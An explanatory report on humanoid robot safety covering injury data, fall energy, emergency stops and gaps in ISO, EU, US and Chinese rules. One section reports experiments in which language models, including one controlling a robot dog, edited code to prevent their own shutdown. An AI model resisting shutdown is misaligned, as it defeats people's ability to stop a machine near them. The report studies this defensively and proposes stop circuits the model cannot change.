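Accident files leave out almost everyone whom strength or speed did save. Suppose robots put workers in danger 1,000 times, and in 900 of them the worker quickly steps back or pulls a hand out. The files will contain only the other 100, so anyone who reads them may conclude that speed never helps, although it worked nine times out of ten.

Near-miss reports could correct this, but more than a third of the Japanese robot makers and users that Saito and colleagues surveyed in 2011 collected no information on accidents or near misses. The injury record therefore supports only the conclusion that, by the time a robot seriously hurt someone, strength and speed usually could have done little to help. Workers may still depend on them on an ordinary day.

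There is also a dispute about how much the worker's own characteristics matter. Lee and colleagues traced 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and argue that risk assessments should cover the operator as well as the machine. The three assessments they examined, from large Korean electronics companies, listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards, but none evaluated the operators' personal characteristics. In two of the three workplaces, people loaded and unloaded parts within two metres of a robot with no barrier in between.

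This supports the worry that assessors rate a hazard as avoidable without asking who has to avoid it. But "unsafe behaviour" can overlap with failures by the company. A worker who reaches past an open guard to free a stuck part has behaved unsafely, but the company has also left the guard open and the machine prone to jamming. The French study attributed most of its cases to company failures of this kind. Where both are at fault, fixing the guard is probably better, because it also protects the next worker.

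### Why the figures say little about collaborative robots

Eurogip gives yearly totals of 107, 72, 119 and 151 accidents for Germany from 2011 to 2014, and of between 10 and 17 for Austria. It warns that such figures cover robots in general, most of which are conventional industrial machines. Frequent injuries from robots with limited force would be important evidence about the contact limits, but these counts can't show whether such injuries are frequent.

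The Ohio study labels 75.7% of its claims "collaborative", but this does not fill the gap, because Suresh and colleagues use the word for work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding in a space shared with a robot. The claims also go back to 2001, five years before ISO's robot standard introduced collaborative operation. Many of the robots must have been ordinary industrial arms with nothing to limit their force.

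Umbreit, an accident insurer's expert, tells employers to use only healthy operators with force-limited robots and to consult the company doctor, because contact is always possible. He also lists being trapped after a safety stop as a source of mental strain, and recommends training in how to get free. His advice explicitly requires a healthy body, which the standards mostly assume without saying so.

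### Humanoids: a lawsuit and some videos

There is much less evidence on humanoids. The best-known allegation about how hard one can hit comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed against the company in US federal court in November 2025. CNBC reported his claims that he had warned executives the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints.

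Figure told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Neither statement is a court's finding. A court could decide whether the dismissal was lawful without determining how hard the robot hits.

If the claim about the refrigerator is true, it suggests a hard blow on a small area. But the claim doesn't include a force, and nobody can properly compare it with the 130 N limit for the skull without knowing the speed, contact area and moving mass. It is relevant only to whether people could withstand a blow, not to whether they could dodge one or switch the robot off.

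Videos are even weaker evidence. In a clip that spread widely in May 2025, a Unitree humanoid hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashes its arms and legs while people nearby back away. In another, from a festival in China that February, a humanoid lurches towards spectators behind a barrier and staff pull it back. Nobody appears to have been hurt in either. The clips don't show whether the cause was a software fault, an operator's mistake or something else.

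People escaped in these incidents, but under easy conditions. The hanging robot couldn't follow anyone, so people only had to step out of reach, and the festival crowd had a barrier and several handlers. We can't tell from these cases what would happen to someone alone with a humanoid in a kitchen.

### What nobody has counted

The most important missing number is exposure, the number of hours people spend near robots. Without it, fewer injuries could mean safer robots or fewer people close to them. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and US deaths stayed roughly level while companies installed far more robots. Both trends suggest the risk per robot has gone down. Suresh and colleagues think better standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. A shrinking factory workforce could also explain part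 of the fall in claims.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than the 41 Layne found over a slightly longer period. The two counts probably used different definitions of "robot". Layne believes 41 is probably too low, because the census has no separate code for robots and the keyword search left out words such as "manipulator". By either count, robots cause a tiny share of deaths at work. Eurogip puts the US total for all workplace deaths in 2014 alone at 4,679.

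Humanoids make the classification problem worse. A search can find an accident if an official wrote "robot" in the description, but it can't distinguish a humanoid from a welding arm unless the description mentions the type. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* notes that injury databases also lack detailed information on how robot incidents happened. Those details are needed to tell whether the person could have pulled free or reached a switch.

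The data also end before companies had put many humanoids to work. Layne's data end in 2017, Ohio's in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022. All three sources cover only people injured at work, so a child knocked over by a robot at home would not appear in them.

Humanoid makers' own operating hours can't yet fill the gap. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours by 2026. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that they injured nobody in that time. A standard rule of thumb says that after n hours without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n:

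3 / 65,000 ≈ 1 injury per 22,000 hours

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year beside such a robot could then expect an injury about every 11 years. The hours don't fully support even this estimate, because those robots worked behind barriers.

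## What happens when someone stops a robot that must balance to stay upright?

Many of the workers in the injury record would have been safer if someone had cut the robot's power before they approached it. Stopping a robot also takes less strength than withstanding it or breaking free, so people will depend more on stop controls as robots become too strong to hold and too fast to outrun. But a two-legged robot needs power to stand. If someone simply cuts the power, a robot as heavy as an adult falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

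### The three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt under power, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires them to be category 0 or 1. Both leave the machine without power, which is usually the safest condition for an arm bolted to the floor. Springs typically clamp the arm's brakes shut when the power is cut, which holds the arm in place, and a software fault can't move it because the motors have no power. The main exceptions to this safety are when the arm has already pinned someone and when the gripper drops what it is holding.

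### Why locking the joints is not enough

An object stays upright by itself if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area of floor that its feet enclose. Unlike a table, a walking robot often doesn't meet this condition and stays up only because its next foot lands in time. If its joints lock in mid-step, it topples like a statue. If they go limp, it crumples and lands closer to its feet, but the fall releases about as much energy.

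*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, concludes that a humanoid with its joints braked and its power off is not necessarily safe. Designers have to assume that any locked pose is unstable. The report also finds that the specialised robot standards make an "unwritten assumption" that the robot's base is either fixed or stable by itself. This assumption is about the machine, but a person's ability to stop the robot safely depends on it. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), a working group began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance, in July 2025 on a three-year timeline.

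### How much energy a fall releases

Take a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor when it stands and 0.2 m when it lies down. The fall releases

E = m g h = 70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 J

A brief blow at the chest limit puts about 1.6 J into the body, so the fall releases about 300 times as much.

The comparison overstates the danger, because a fall doesn't put all its energy into one body part. The floor takes much of it, the robot's own structure bends or breaks, and some goes into pushing the person aside. A rough model shows how much might be left for the chest. Treat the robot as a uniform rod of length L = 1.8 m, hinged at the feet. When it has tipped through an angle θ, its top is moving at

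v = √(3 g L (1 − cos θ))

The top reaches someone standing 1.2 m away when θ is about 42°. It is then about 1.3 m above the floor, which is chest height for many adults, and moving at 3.7 m/s. The effective mass at the end of a hinged rod is a third of the total, or 23 kg. Using the same 40 kg chest as before, the energy available to compress it is

E = ½ × 3.7² × (23 × 40) / (23 + 40) ≈ 100 J

The blow comes down at a slant, so the chest would probably take somewhat less than estimated. A real chest also doesn't behave like a simple spring under such a load. But the blow would be within the limit only if the estimate were about 60 times too high.

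The danger continues after the impact. The robot weighs about 690 N and the clamping limit for the chest is 140 N, so a robot lying across someone exceeds the limit if just over a fifth of its weight rests on their chest. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap pets, toddlers or elderly people. The average humanoid in the database they used weighs 66 kg and is 163 cm tall, and nearly all the models have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

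In the rod model, a robot that starts from rest with a 5° lean takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. An alert adult can step aside in that time, but someone sitting, kneeling or using a walking frame may not be able to. Stopping the robot safely would then depend on the person's ability to get away from it, which the stop button should have made unnecessary.

### Getting down before the power goes

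The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop that ends in a stable position. Agility Robotics has added one to Digit. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and can also sit down when someone comes near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

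Sitting or kneeling lets the robot rest on a broader base, so that cutting the power no longer topples it. The robot also has less far to fall if it does tip over. If the 70 kg robot first lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, a later fall releases about 140 J instead of 480 J.

Lowering the robot takes little energy, because gravity pulls it down and the motors mostly act as brakes. The robot has to absorb about 340 J on the way down, and a phone battery stores more than a hundred times that. A small backup supply could therefore power the descent if the robot lost its main battery, provided the backup can deliver current fast enough. Controlling the descent is harder, because the robot has to track the positions of its joints, keep its balance and move its legs in the right order, perhaps while the fault that caused the stop is still present.

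| Response | What has to keep working | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the joints | Brakes | The robot topples unless its pose happens to be stable |
| Kneel or sit, then cut the power | Leg motors, joint and balance sensors, balance control and a second or so of power | A person or an object may be where the robot comes down |
| Step clear, then kneel or sit | All of the above, plus sensors and software that find free floor | The robot keeps moving after someone has told it to stop |
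| Stand still under power | Motors, balance control and the battery, for as long as the stop lasts | A shove or a second fault can topple it, and the motors can still move it |
| Fall away from people | Sensors that locate people, and enough control to choose a direction | The fall still releases its full energy, and there may be people on every side |

Standing still under power is a category 2 stop, so it doesn't count as an emergency stop under ISO 13850. It suits a short pause while someone walks past, but it is a poor response to a fault in the balance controller because it relies on that controller.

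Prather and Keller sketch a scale for comparing how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the power simply goes off. At level 1, brakes absorb the robot's energy, and at level 2, the robot curls up regardless of what is around it. A level 3 robot senses its surroundings and moves to a safe state, and a sub-level covers robots that keep enough power in their joints to do this after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot always moves so that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by leaning in a direction that would make it collapse away from them.

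Level 4 is the only level that protects people even if nothing in the robot works after the fault, but it restricts the robot all the time. A robot that must always be ready to fall away from people can't lean towards a patient or work in the middle of a crowd. Levels 1 to 3 allow more useful movement but depend on some equipment still working. Level 0 doesn't need any working equipment, but it lets the robot fall wherever it is.

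Balancing robots also have difficulty meeting a rule that Prather and Keller find in most safety standards: "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A fixed arm can usually obey it by braking. A humanoid that swings an arm or takes a quick step to regain its balance might hit someone who was safe before the stop began. If it stayed still to obey the rule literally, it might fall on them instead. Somebody has to decide which risk is smaller, and the answer is different in an empty warehouse aisle than in a hospital ward.

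The usual reliability grades don't measure whether the robot gets down safely. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller provides functions that meet performance level d, a grade that limits the control system's rate of dangerous failures. Suppose the control system always works, but wet floors, stairs and awkward loads make the kneeling movement fail once in every 100 attempts. A site that stops its robots ten times a day would then see a fall about every ten days. Prather and Keller argue more generally that success rates describe balance better than failures per hour. Their proposed tests include deliberately destabilising a robot and measuring how often it recovers, how hard it lands and what pose it ends in. When they wrote, nobody had published a standard test method specifically for humanoids.

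### Why Brooks keeps three metres away

The best-known warning about falls comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several families of factory robots. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He predicts that nobody will get such robots certified for spaces shared with people until someone invents a much safer way of walking on two legs.

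His argument starts with how the robots balance. People walk with springy legs that store energy in the tendons and return it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and when they detect a wobble, powerful motors add energy to correct it. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the excess energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs have nothing to push against and accelerate through the air until they hit something. So a limb's energy can come from the motors as well as from the fall.

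Brooks then warns against judging full-size robots by the half-size ones that people happily stand beside at demonstrations. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8, and he concludes that the robot needs eight times the energy. For a fall the ratio is worse, because the centre of mass also drops twice as far:

E = m g h, so the energy rises by 2³ × 2 = 16 times

By this calculation, a half-size copy of the 70 kg robot would release only about 30 J. But real robots are not scaled copies of each other. Digit 5 is only 13 cm taller than 1X's NEO but more than four times as heavy. For the same 0.7 m drop, NEO would release about 210 J and Digit 5 about 890 J. Brooks's warning therefore applies much more strongly to some full-size robots than to others, although even 210 J is about 130 times the energy that a blow at the chest limit puts into the body.

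A simple calculation also gives about three metres. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration and not a recommendation, keeping people outside a circle whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel. A 1.8 m robot that stumbles forward for one second at walking pace (1.4 m/s) before falling could reach about 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2 m. For a robot standing still, three metres is probably more than necessary.

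Agility replied in the comments under the essay. The commenter, writing as "we", said that older Digits had fibreglass springs and that newer ones produce the same springiness through motor control. The commenter agreed that the standards had to expand and that the robots belonged behind barriers for now, but called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave the barriers "conservative". Brooks, unconvinced, wrote that he had been too close to a Digit when it fell a few years earlier and hadn't dared go near a walking one since.

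The two sides disagree less about physics than about timing. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, written before the launch of Digit 5, says the company keeps every deployed robot behind barriers when the robot presents motion and stability risks. Agility announced Digit 5 about a year after the exchange and plans early access for the first half of 2027, which would be within the 24 months. However, Agility aims for the robot to work near people at a safe distance, which is compatible with much of Brooks's advice but falls far short of making a robot that someone can lean on.

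### Who can reach the button

Emergency stops in factories depend on a trained person being close by. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company, on a system that includes a pendant that a human manager can use to stop a robot immediately. The pendant is for the customer's staff on site, who still have to be watching and, with a large fleet, have to stop the right robot.

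A person trapped by the robot probably isn't carrying the pendant. They could press a button on the robot's body if they had a hand free and the button wasn't on the far side. Otherwise they have to shout for help, which may not come if they are alone in the house.

Anyone close enough to press a stop button on the robot is also close enough for the robot to fall on them. The Ohio worker faced the same kind of problem when he reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch and the vehicle ran over his hand. An untrained bystander may also not know the button exists, or may hesitate to press it on somebody else's expensive machine.

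Children raise the opposite concern, because a four-year-old can easily press a large red button and may do it for fun. Stopping a fixed arm this way interrupts production for a few minutes, but if a robot responds by falling over, it could hit the child standing beside it. A stop button that the public can reach therefore has to be harmless when someone presses it for no reason, which is a stricter requirement than a fenced factory robot has to meet.

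### When the radio link drops

A person can press a wireless stop without approaching the robot. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* describes a wearable version that sends commands certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 3. SIL is another scale for the reliability of safety functions, and SIL 3 is roughly equivalent to performance level e. The certification covers the command and can't guarantee that the robot is able to carry it out safely.

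A radio link can fail, so designers usually have the transmitter send a continual "all is well" message and make the robot stop if the message is lost. This is sensible for a machine that is safe when stopped, but a robot that falls when it stops creates a hazard every time the signal is lost.

Agility's third-generation Digit had only one functional safety feature, a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with that controller. Agility later moved a safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also brings the robot to a controlled halt if it loses communication.

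This matters more in larger fleets. Suppose each robot loses its signal once in 1,000 working hours. A single robot working 2,000 hours a year would lose it twice a year, but a fleet of 500 would have a dropout every two hours. Waiting longer before reacting would reduce needless stops, but a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second, and it might fail to respond to a real emergency in that time.

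### A box or a person in its arms

A load makes it harder to stop safely. If a 70 kg robot holds a 15 kg box half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

15 × 0.5 / 85 ≈ 0.09 m

A foot might extend only about 15 cm in front of the ankle, so the box could use up more than half of the robot's margin against tipping forward. The robot can lean back to compensate, but only while its balance control works. A stop routine tested with empty hands may therefore fail when the robot is carrying a full box.

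Whether a robot's hand should let go when the robot is stopped depends on what the hand is holding, which a simple stop circuit can't determine. Prather and Keller cite guidance that a robot gripper should not drop its load when it loses power. A gripper that stays closed without power satisfies this guidance, but it would also stay closed on someone's wrist.

A care robot lifting someone out of bed is the hardest case. If it lets go, the person drops. If it freezes, the person stays suspended in a position that may hurt them. If it loses power, both fall. The best response is probably to lower the person slowly to the bed or floor and then let go, but that requires nearly everything in the robot to keep working. Prather and Keller note that holding people this way is outside the scope of the current standard for collaborative robots.

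### When the software interferes with the stop

So far the robot has tried to obey the button, but Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a robot sometimes didn't. The researchers put a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. A red button in the room was labelled as the dog's shutdown button, and pressing it would shut the dog down at its next action.

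In some trials the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, such as by changing the relevant code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the underlying rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

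Researchers disagree about why models do this. The robot test followed a larger study without robots, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both from 2025), sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The wording and position of the instructions strongly affected the results. According to BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than a drive for self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

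The reason helps predict what other models will do, but it doesn't matter to someone standing beside the robot, because the button fails either way. The robot dog's shutdown was vulnerable because it ran through code that the model could edit. A well-established engineering remedy is to wire the button to a separate circuit that cuts the power and that the model cannot change.

A separate circuit that cuts the power is probably enough for a robot dog. If a 15 kg robot dog collapses and its centre of mass drops 20 cm, it releases about 30 J close to the floor, and most people nearby would be unhurt. The model controlling a 70 kg humanoid couldn't prevent such a circuit from cutting the power either, but the robot would then fall and release 480 J.

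To avoid a fall, the robot has to kneel or sit first, and something has to control that movement. If the language model or any software it can change does so, the stop again depends on the system it is supposed to override. A simpler controller that the model can't alter, with its own sensors and backup power, could control the movement instead. It would have to take over mid-step, from whatever pose the robot was in, and some poses may make a fall unavoidable. An independent stop circuit therefore solves the problem only if the robot can reach a safe resting state without the model's help.

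## Which safety rules cover humanoid robots, and what do they leave out?

No standards body has yet published an international safety standard for robots that must balance to stay upright. A company that wants to use a walking humanoid near people has to borrow rules written for other machines, and which rules it borrows depends mostly on where the robot will work. Factories have the most detailed rules, while homes and public places have far fewer. The rules rarely deal directly with a person who cannot resist the robot, get away from it or stop it.

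The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation lists safety standards, high costs and a weak business case among the obstacles to wider use.

### Factories and warehouses

ISO 10218, the voluntary standard for industrial robots, is relevant to humanoids because their arms can do some of the same work as a factory robot's. Its 2025 edition excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can get near, so it could apply to a humanoid stacking boxes in a closed warehouse but not to the same robot greeting customers in a shop.

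Even in the warehouse, ISO 10218 covers a humanoid's arms, but no standard covers its legs. In 2025 MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, circulated ISO's proposal for a new standard. The proposal gave two reasons why the existing standards were not enough: ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, addresses them but excludes machines that balance actively, as humanoids do.

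A general standard for industrial mobile robots won't close this gap, because ISO's working draft excludes actively balanced robots. The standard might cover a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base, but it would not cover the same torso on legs.

The 2025 edition's change from "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application" also makes more work for humanoid users. Whoever installs the robot has to assess the whole job, including the tool, the load and the people nearby. This is manageable for an arm that repeats one task, but humanoids are sold on their ability to change jobs, and each new job may need a new assessment.

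Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude actively balanced robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It requires the robot to stay stable while travelling, but the only cause of instability it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A walking robot can also fall when it is carrying nothing. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on a third part of this series, which sets out what companies must do to use the robots safely.

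Companies can borrow individual clauses from these standards for now. Prather and Keller accept that this is common practice but warn against choosing clauses "à la carte". For example, the contact limits for collaborative work assume that a person and a robot arm share a space on purpose, and Prather and Keller consider chance collisions with bystanders generally outside the scope of these limits. Even if a company shows that its humanoid stays within the chest limit, the robot may not be safe for a passer-by who doesn't know it is coming.

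### The standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the largest gap. It covers actively balanced robots, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, the latest stage on record. It still has to pass a wider vote of ISO's members and usually a final vote. Its three-year schedule began in July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

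A European version of ISO's draft has been in preparation since January 2026, and manufacturers may later be able to use it to show that their robots comply with EU law.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also covers only the robot and leaves installation for a particular job to a separate Part 2. Many protections for weaker people would belong in Part 2, because the installer is the one who can find out who works there, whether they have room to step back, and who can reach a stop button.

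The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. This could leave out some of today's humanoids, since the robotics federation says current applications often require a remote human operator, as LiveNews.co.nz reports. If such a robot pinned someone against a shelf, that person would depend on an operator who might see them only through the robot's cameras.

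ISO's public summary gives the scope but none of the requirements, so it is too early to tell whether the draft relies on people stepping aside. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This is sensible while designs are changing so quickly, but a manufacturer could achieve those outcomes for fit adults only, unless the standard also specifies whom the robot must be safe for.

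### Shops, hotels and streets

Outside industry, the main standard is ISO 13482, which is also voluntary. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition and extends coverage to commercial service robots. In June 2026 it was still awaiting formal approval, about 11 months after ISO registered it as a final draft.

The 2024 draft revision seems to suit humanoids better than the industrial standards do. According to ISO, it applies to a robot with several intended uses as long as one of those uses is within the draft's scope. A hotel's humanoid could therefore be covered even if some of its jobs would not qualify on their own.

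The draft also gives balance more attention than the 2014 edition, with separate clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision, and another on stability control. Prather and Keller report that the 2014 edition only tells designers to minimise instability due to failure or foreseeable misuse, and refers them to two wheelchair standards. Wheelchair standards are little help with a robot that keeps its balance by taking steps.

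The draft excludes industrial, medical and military robots, as well as robots used to exercise state authority. It might therefore cover a humanoid security guard in a shopping centre but not a police humanoid, even though the police robot is probably more likely to deliberately use force against someone who cannot resist it.

Prather and Keller point to ISO/TR 4448-1, a 2024 technical report that covers robots on pavements and roadsides and explicitly includes legged ones. It gives governments a framework for regulating machines that pick up and drop off goods or people at the kerb. It also introduces a "shy distance", the minimum a robot should try to keep from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders". This distance applies whether or not the person notices the robot, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's reflexes. But the report is only guidance, and the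 shy distance doesn't help a person after a robot has fallen on them.

### Homes

ISO 13482 applies in homes too, but the draft revision excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. The top speed that 1X lists for its home robot, NEO, is 6.2 m/s:

6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 km/h

If NEO can run that fast in use, it could be too fast for the draft standard meant to cover home robots. 1X could bring it within scope by capping its speed in software. The draft also excludes toy robots and has no requirements for transporting people.

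The last omission matters for care robots because someone in a robot's arms is less able to resist or escape than anyone else. ISO 25874, another robot safety standard at the working draft stage, also excludes transporting or lifting people. If a care robot counts as a medical device, medical rules apply instead.

Under the ISO 13482 draft, as in industry, how reliable a safety function must be depends partly on how easily people can avoid a hazard. A designer can ask who works in a factory, but the people around a home robot might include a toddler, a grandparent with dementia and a visitor who has never seen a humanoid. The draft also has a clause on moving the robot in an emergency, which could help a rescuer free someone, but a person who lives alone may have no one to help.

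### European Union law

Unlike the standards, the EU's Machinery Regulation will be binding from 20 January 2027, and it covers machines for the home as well as for work. Several of its requirements fit humanoids well, although its drafters wrote them for machinery in general.

An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Neither option relies on a person being strong or quick. Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets someone stop or start it remotely, or move it to a safe position. These requirements offer the clearest protection in any of these rules for a person who cannot escape, at least until the robot touches them.

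The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that change how they act through machine learning. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These limits are easy to define for a robot that sorts parcels in one room, but the manufacturer of a general-purpose humanoid could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", which would rule out very little.

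Before a machine goes on sale, an independent body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system in it that performs a safety function. A learned vision system that stops the robot when it detects a person would need this assessment. A language model that only selects which room to tidy first probably would not, even though its output determines how often the robot comes near people.

Other clauses are hard for a balancing robot to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to overturn or fall in use, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and must trigger protective movements where necessary. Read strictly, these clauses rule out a humanoid that collapses onto the person who pressed the button, but they could allow one that reliably kneels before shutting down.

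The regulation mentions human strength in a clause on ergonomics, which requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, mainly so that using the machine doesn't strain them. Operators are people who run, clean, repair or otherwise handle the machine, so the clause doesn't cover a child walking past. Another clause requires a way to summon help if a person could become shut inside a machine. No equally specific rule covers a person outside the machine who is caught in its grip, though the manufacturer's general duty to reduce risks still applies.

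A manufacturer may eventually be able to use the revised ISO 13482 to show that it meets the regulation, because the draft has an annex relating the standard to the regulation. Until then, makers of home humanoids will have to do more themselves to show compliance.

### United States law

The US has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots. Employers must follow general rules, such as those on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance. They also have a duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The voluntary robot standards can help show that a hazard is recognised and that employers know how to reduce it.

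This duty is broad enough to cover a worker who cannot push a humanoid away, but it doesn't specify how the employer should protect that worker. Inspectors also have less to rely on when no standard exists for the type of robot. They could perhaps use the manufacturer's warnings instead, such as Unitree's request that users keep people at a safe distance.

The duty protects employees, but not customers or passers-by. OSHA's policy also exempts people who employ someone in their own home for ordinary domestic work, including childcare. A nanny working beside a family's humanoid would therefore have less protection than a warehouse worker beside the same model.

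The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous robot sold to households, and companies have to report defects that could create a substantial hazard. But companies generally don't need the commission's approval before they start selling, so the owners of a home humanoid could be the first to find out that they can't break free from it.

### China's planned rules

Unlike the EU and the US, China is preparing binding rules specifically for humanoids. Its standards programme began with voluntary documents. Huanqiu's news report *人形机器人产业迎利好* (2025) describes a new committee under the industry ministry that put general safety rules among its most urgent tasks. In July 2026 the ministry proposed industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

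Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft guideline that would greatly expand the programme. It calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice. The standards would cover testing, safety, ethics and ways of grading what a robot can do. The ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models by July, over half of the world total.

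Then, on 2 December, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) and gave the public a week to comment. Xinhua names three that concern humanoids, on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. These are plans to write standards, so the final requirements may take a long time. Once a mandatory standard takes effect, Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet it.

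The plans for the ethics standard have drawn the most attention. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) focuses on a one-click switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode. According to Xinhua, the robot would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and the user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact.

The confirmation rule gives the person control before the robot touches them, but Xinhua doesn't mention any requirement for how they could end the contact, for example if a hug became too tight. Someone with advanced dementia might also be unable to give meaningful confirmation. Rules on force, release and stopping would naturally belong in the mechanical safety standard, but its contents are still unknown.

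### What the IEEE study group recommended

Prather and Keller recommend starting with a classification of robots. Their study group suggests sorting all robots by what they can physically do, how they behave and where people use them. The group chose not to define "humanoid", because a narrow definition would leave out too many machines and a broad one would be useless.

One of its example scales ranks robots by who or what they encounter. The lowest level is complete separation from people and other robots. The higher levels cover encounters with other robots, then trained people, then untrained people, and finally vulnerable groups such as children, older people and patients. A robot suitable for trained warehouse staff would have to meet further requirements before it could work in a nursery. None of the other documents discussed here grades robots so directly by the abilities of the people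 around them.

The scale could still fail to account for some individuals. A trained worker with a broken arm may not be able to push a robot away, and a visitor to the warehouse may lack both training and strength. A site would therefore have to choose the level for the most vulnerable person who could be there, not the typical one.

The group wants IEEE and the standards body ASTM to develop measurements and tests for stability. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, would then use these to set minimum safety thresholds. Testers might make a robot walk over uneven ground or load its arms, and count how often it falls. The group admits that nobody has shown that robots passing such tests will also do well at several tasks at once in a real workplace. It recommends further research on this and requirements for how a robot handles a fall.

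Its recommendations on human interaction draw on only 50 survey responses and 12 interviews, which are better evidence of what people expect than of how they behave near a robot. The most common response about appearance was that a human shape makes people overestimate what a robot can do, including how aware it is and how safe it is to stand near. People who wrongly think the robot has seen them may not step aside in time.

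The group therefore wants standards for movements that show what the robot is about to do, and for how manufacturers explain its limits. It also recommends safe-fall zones, and stop controls that people with different physical abilities can use, perhaps with new ways to trigger them remotely. It does not settle how often a humanoid may malfunction before the risk becomes unacceptable.

### The rules side by side

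| Rule and place | Legal force | Does it cover a walking humanoid? | What protects someone who cannot resist, escape or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, factories | Voluntary | The arms, but not the risks of walking | Fences and contact limits, though some clauses count on escape |
| ISO 3691-4, factories | Voluntary | No | Nothing, because the robot is out of scope |
| ISO 25785-1, factories | Voluntary, in draft | Yes, unless an operator fully controls its travel | Requirements not yet public |
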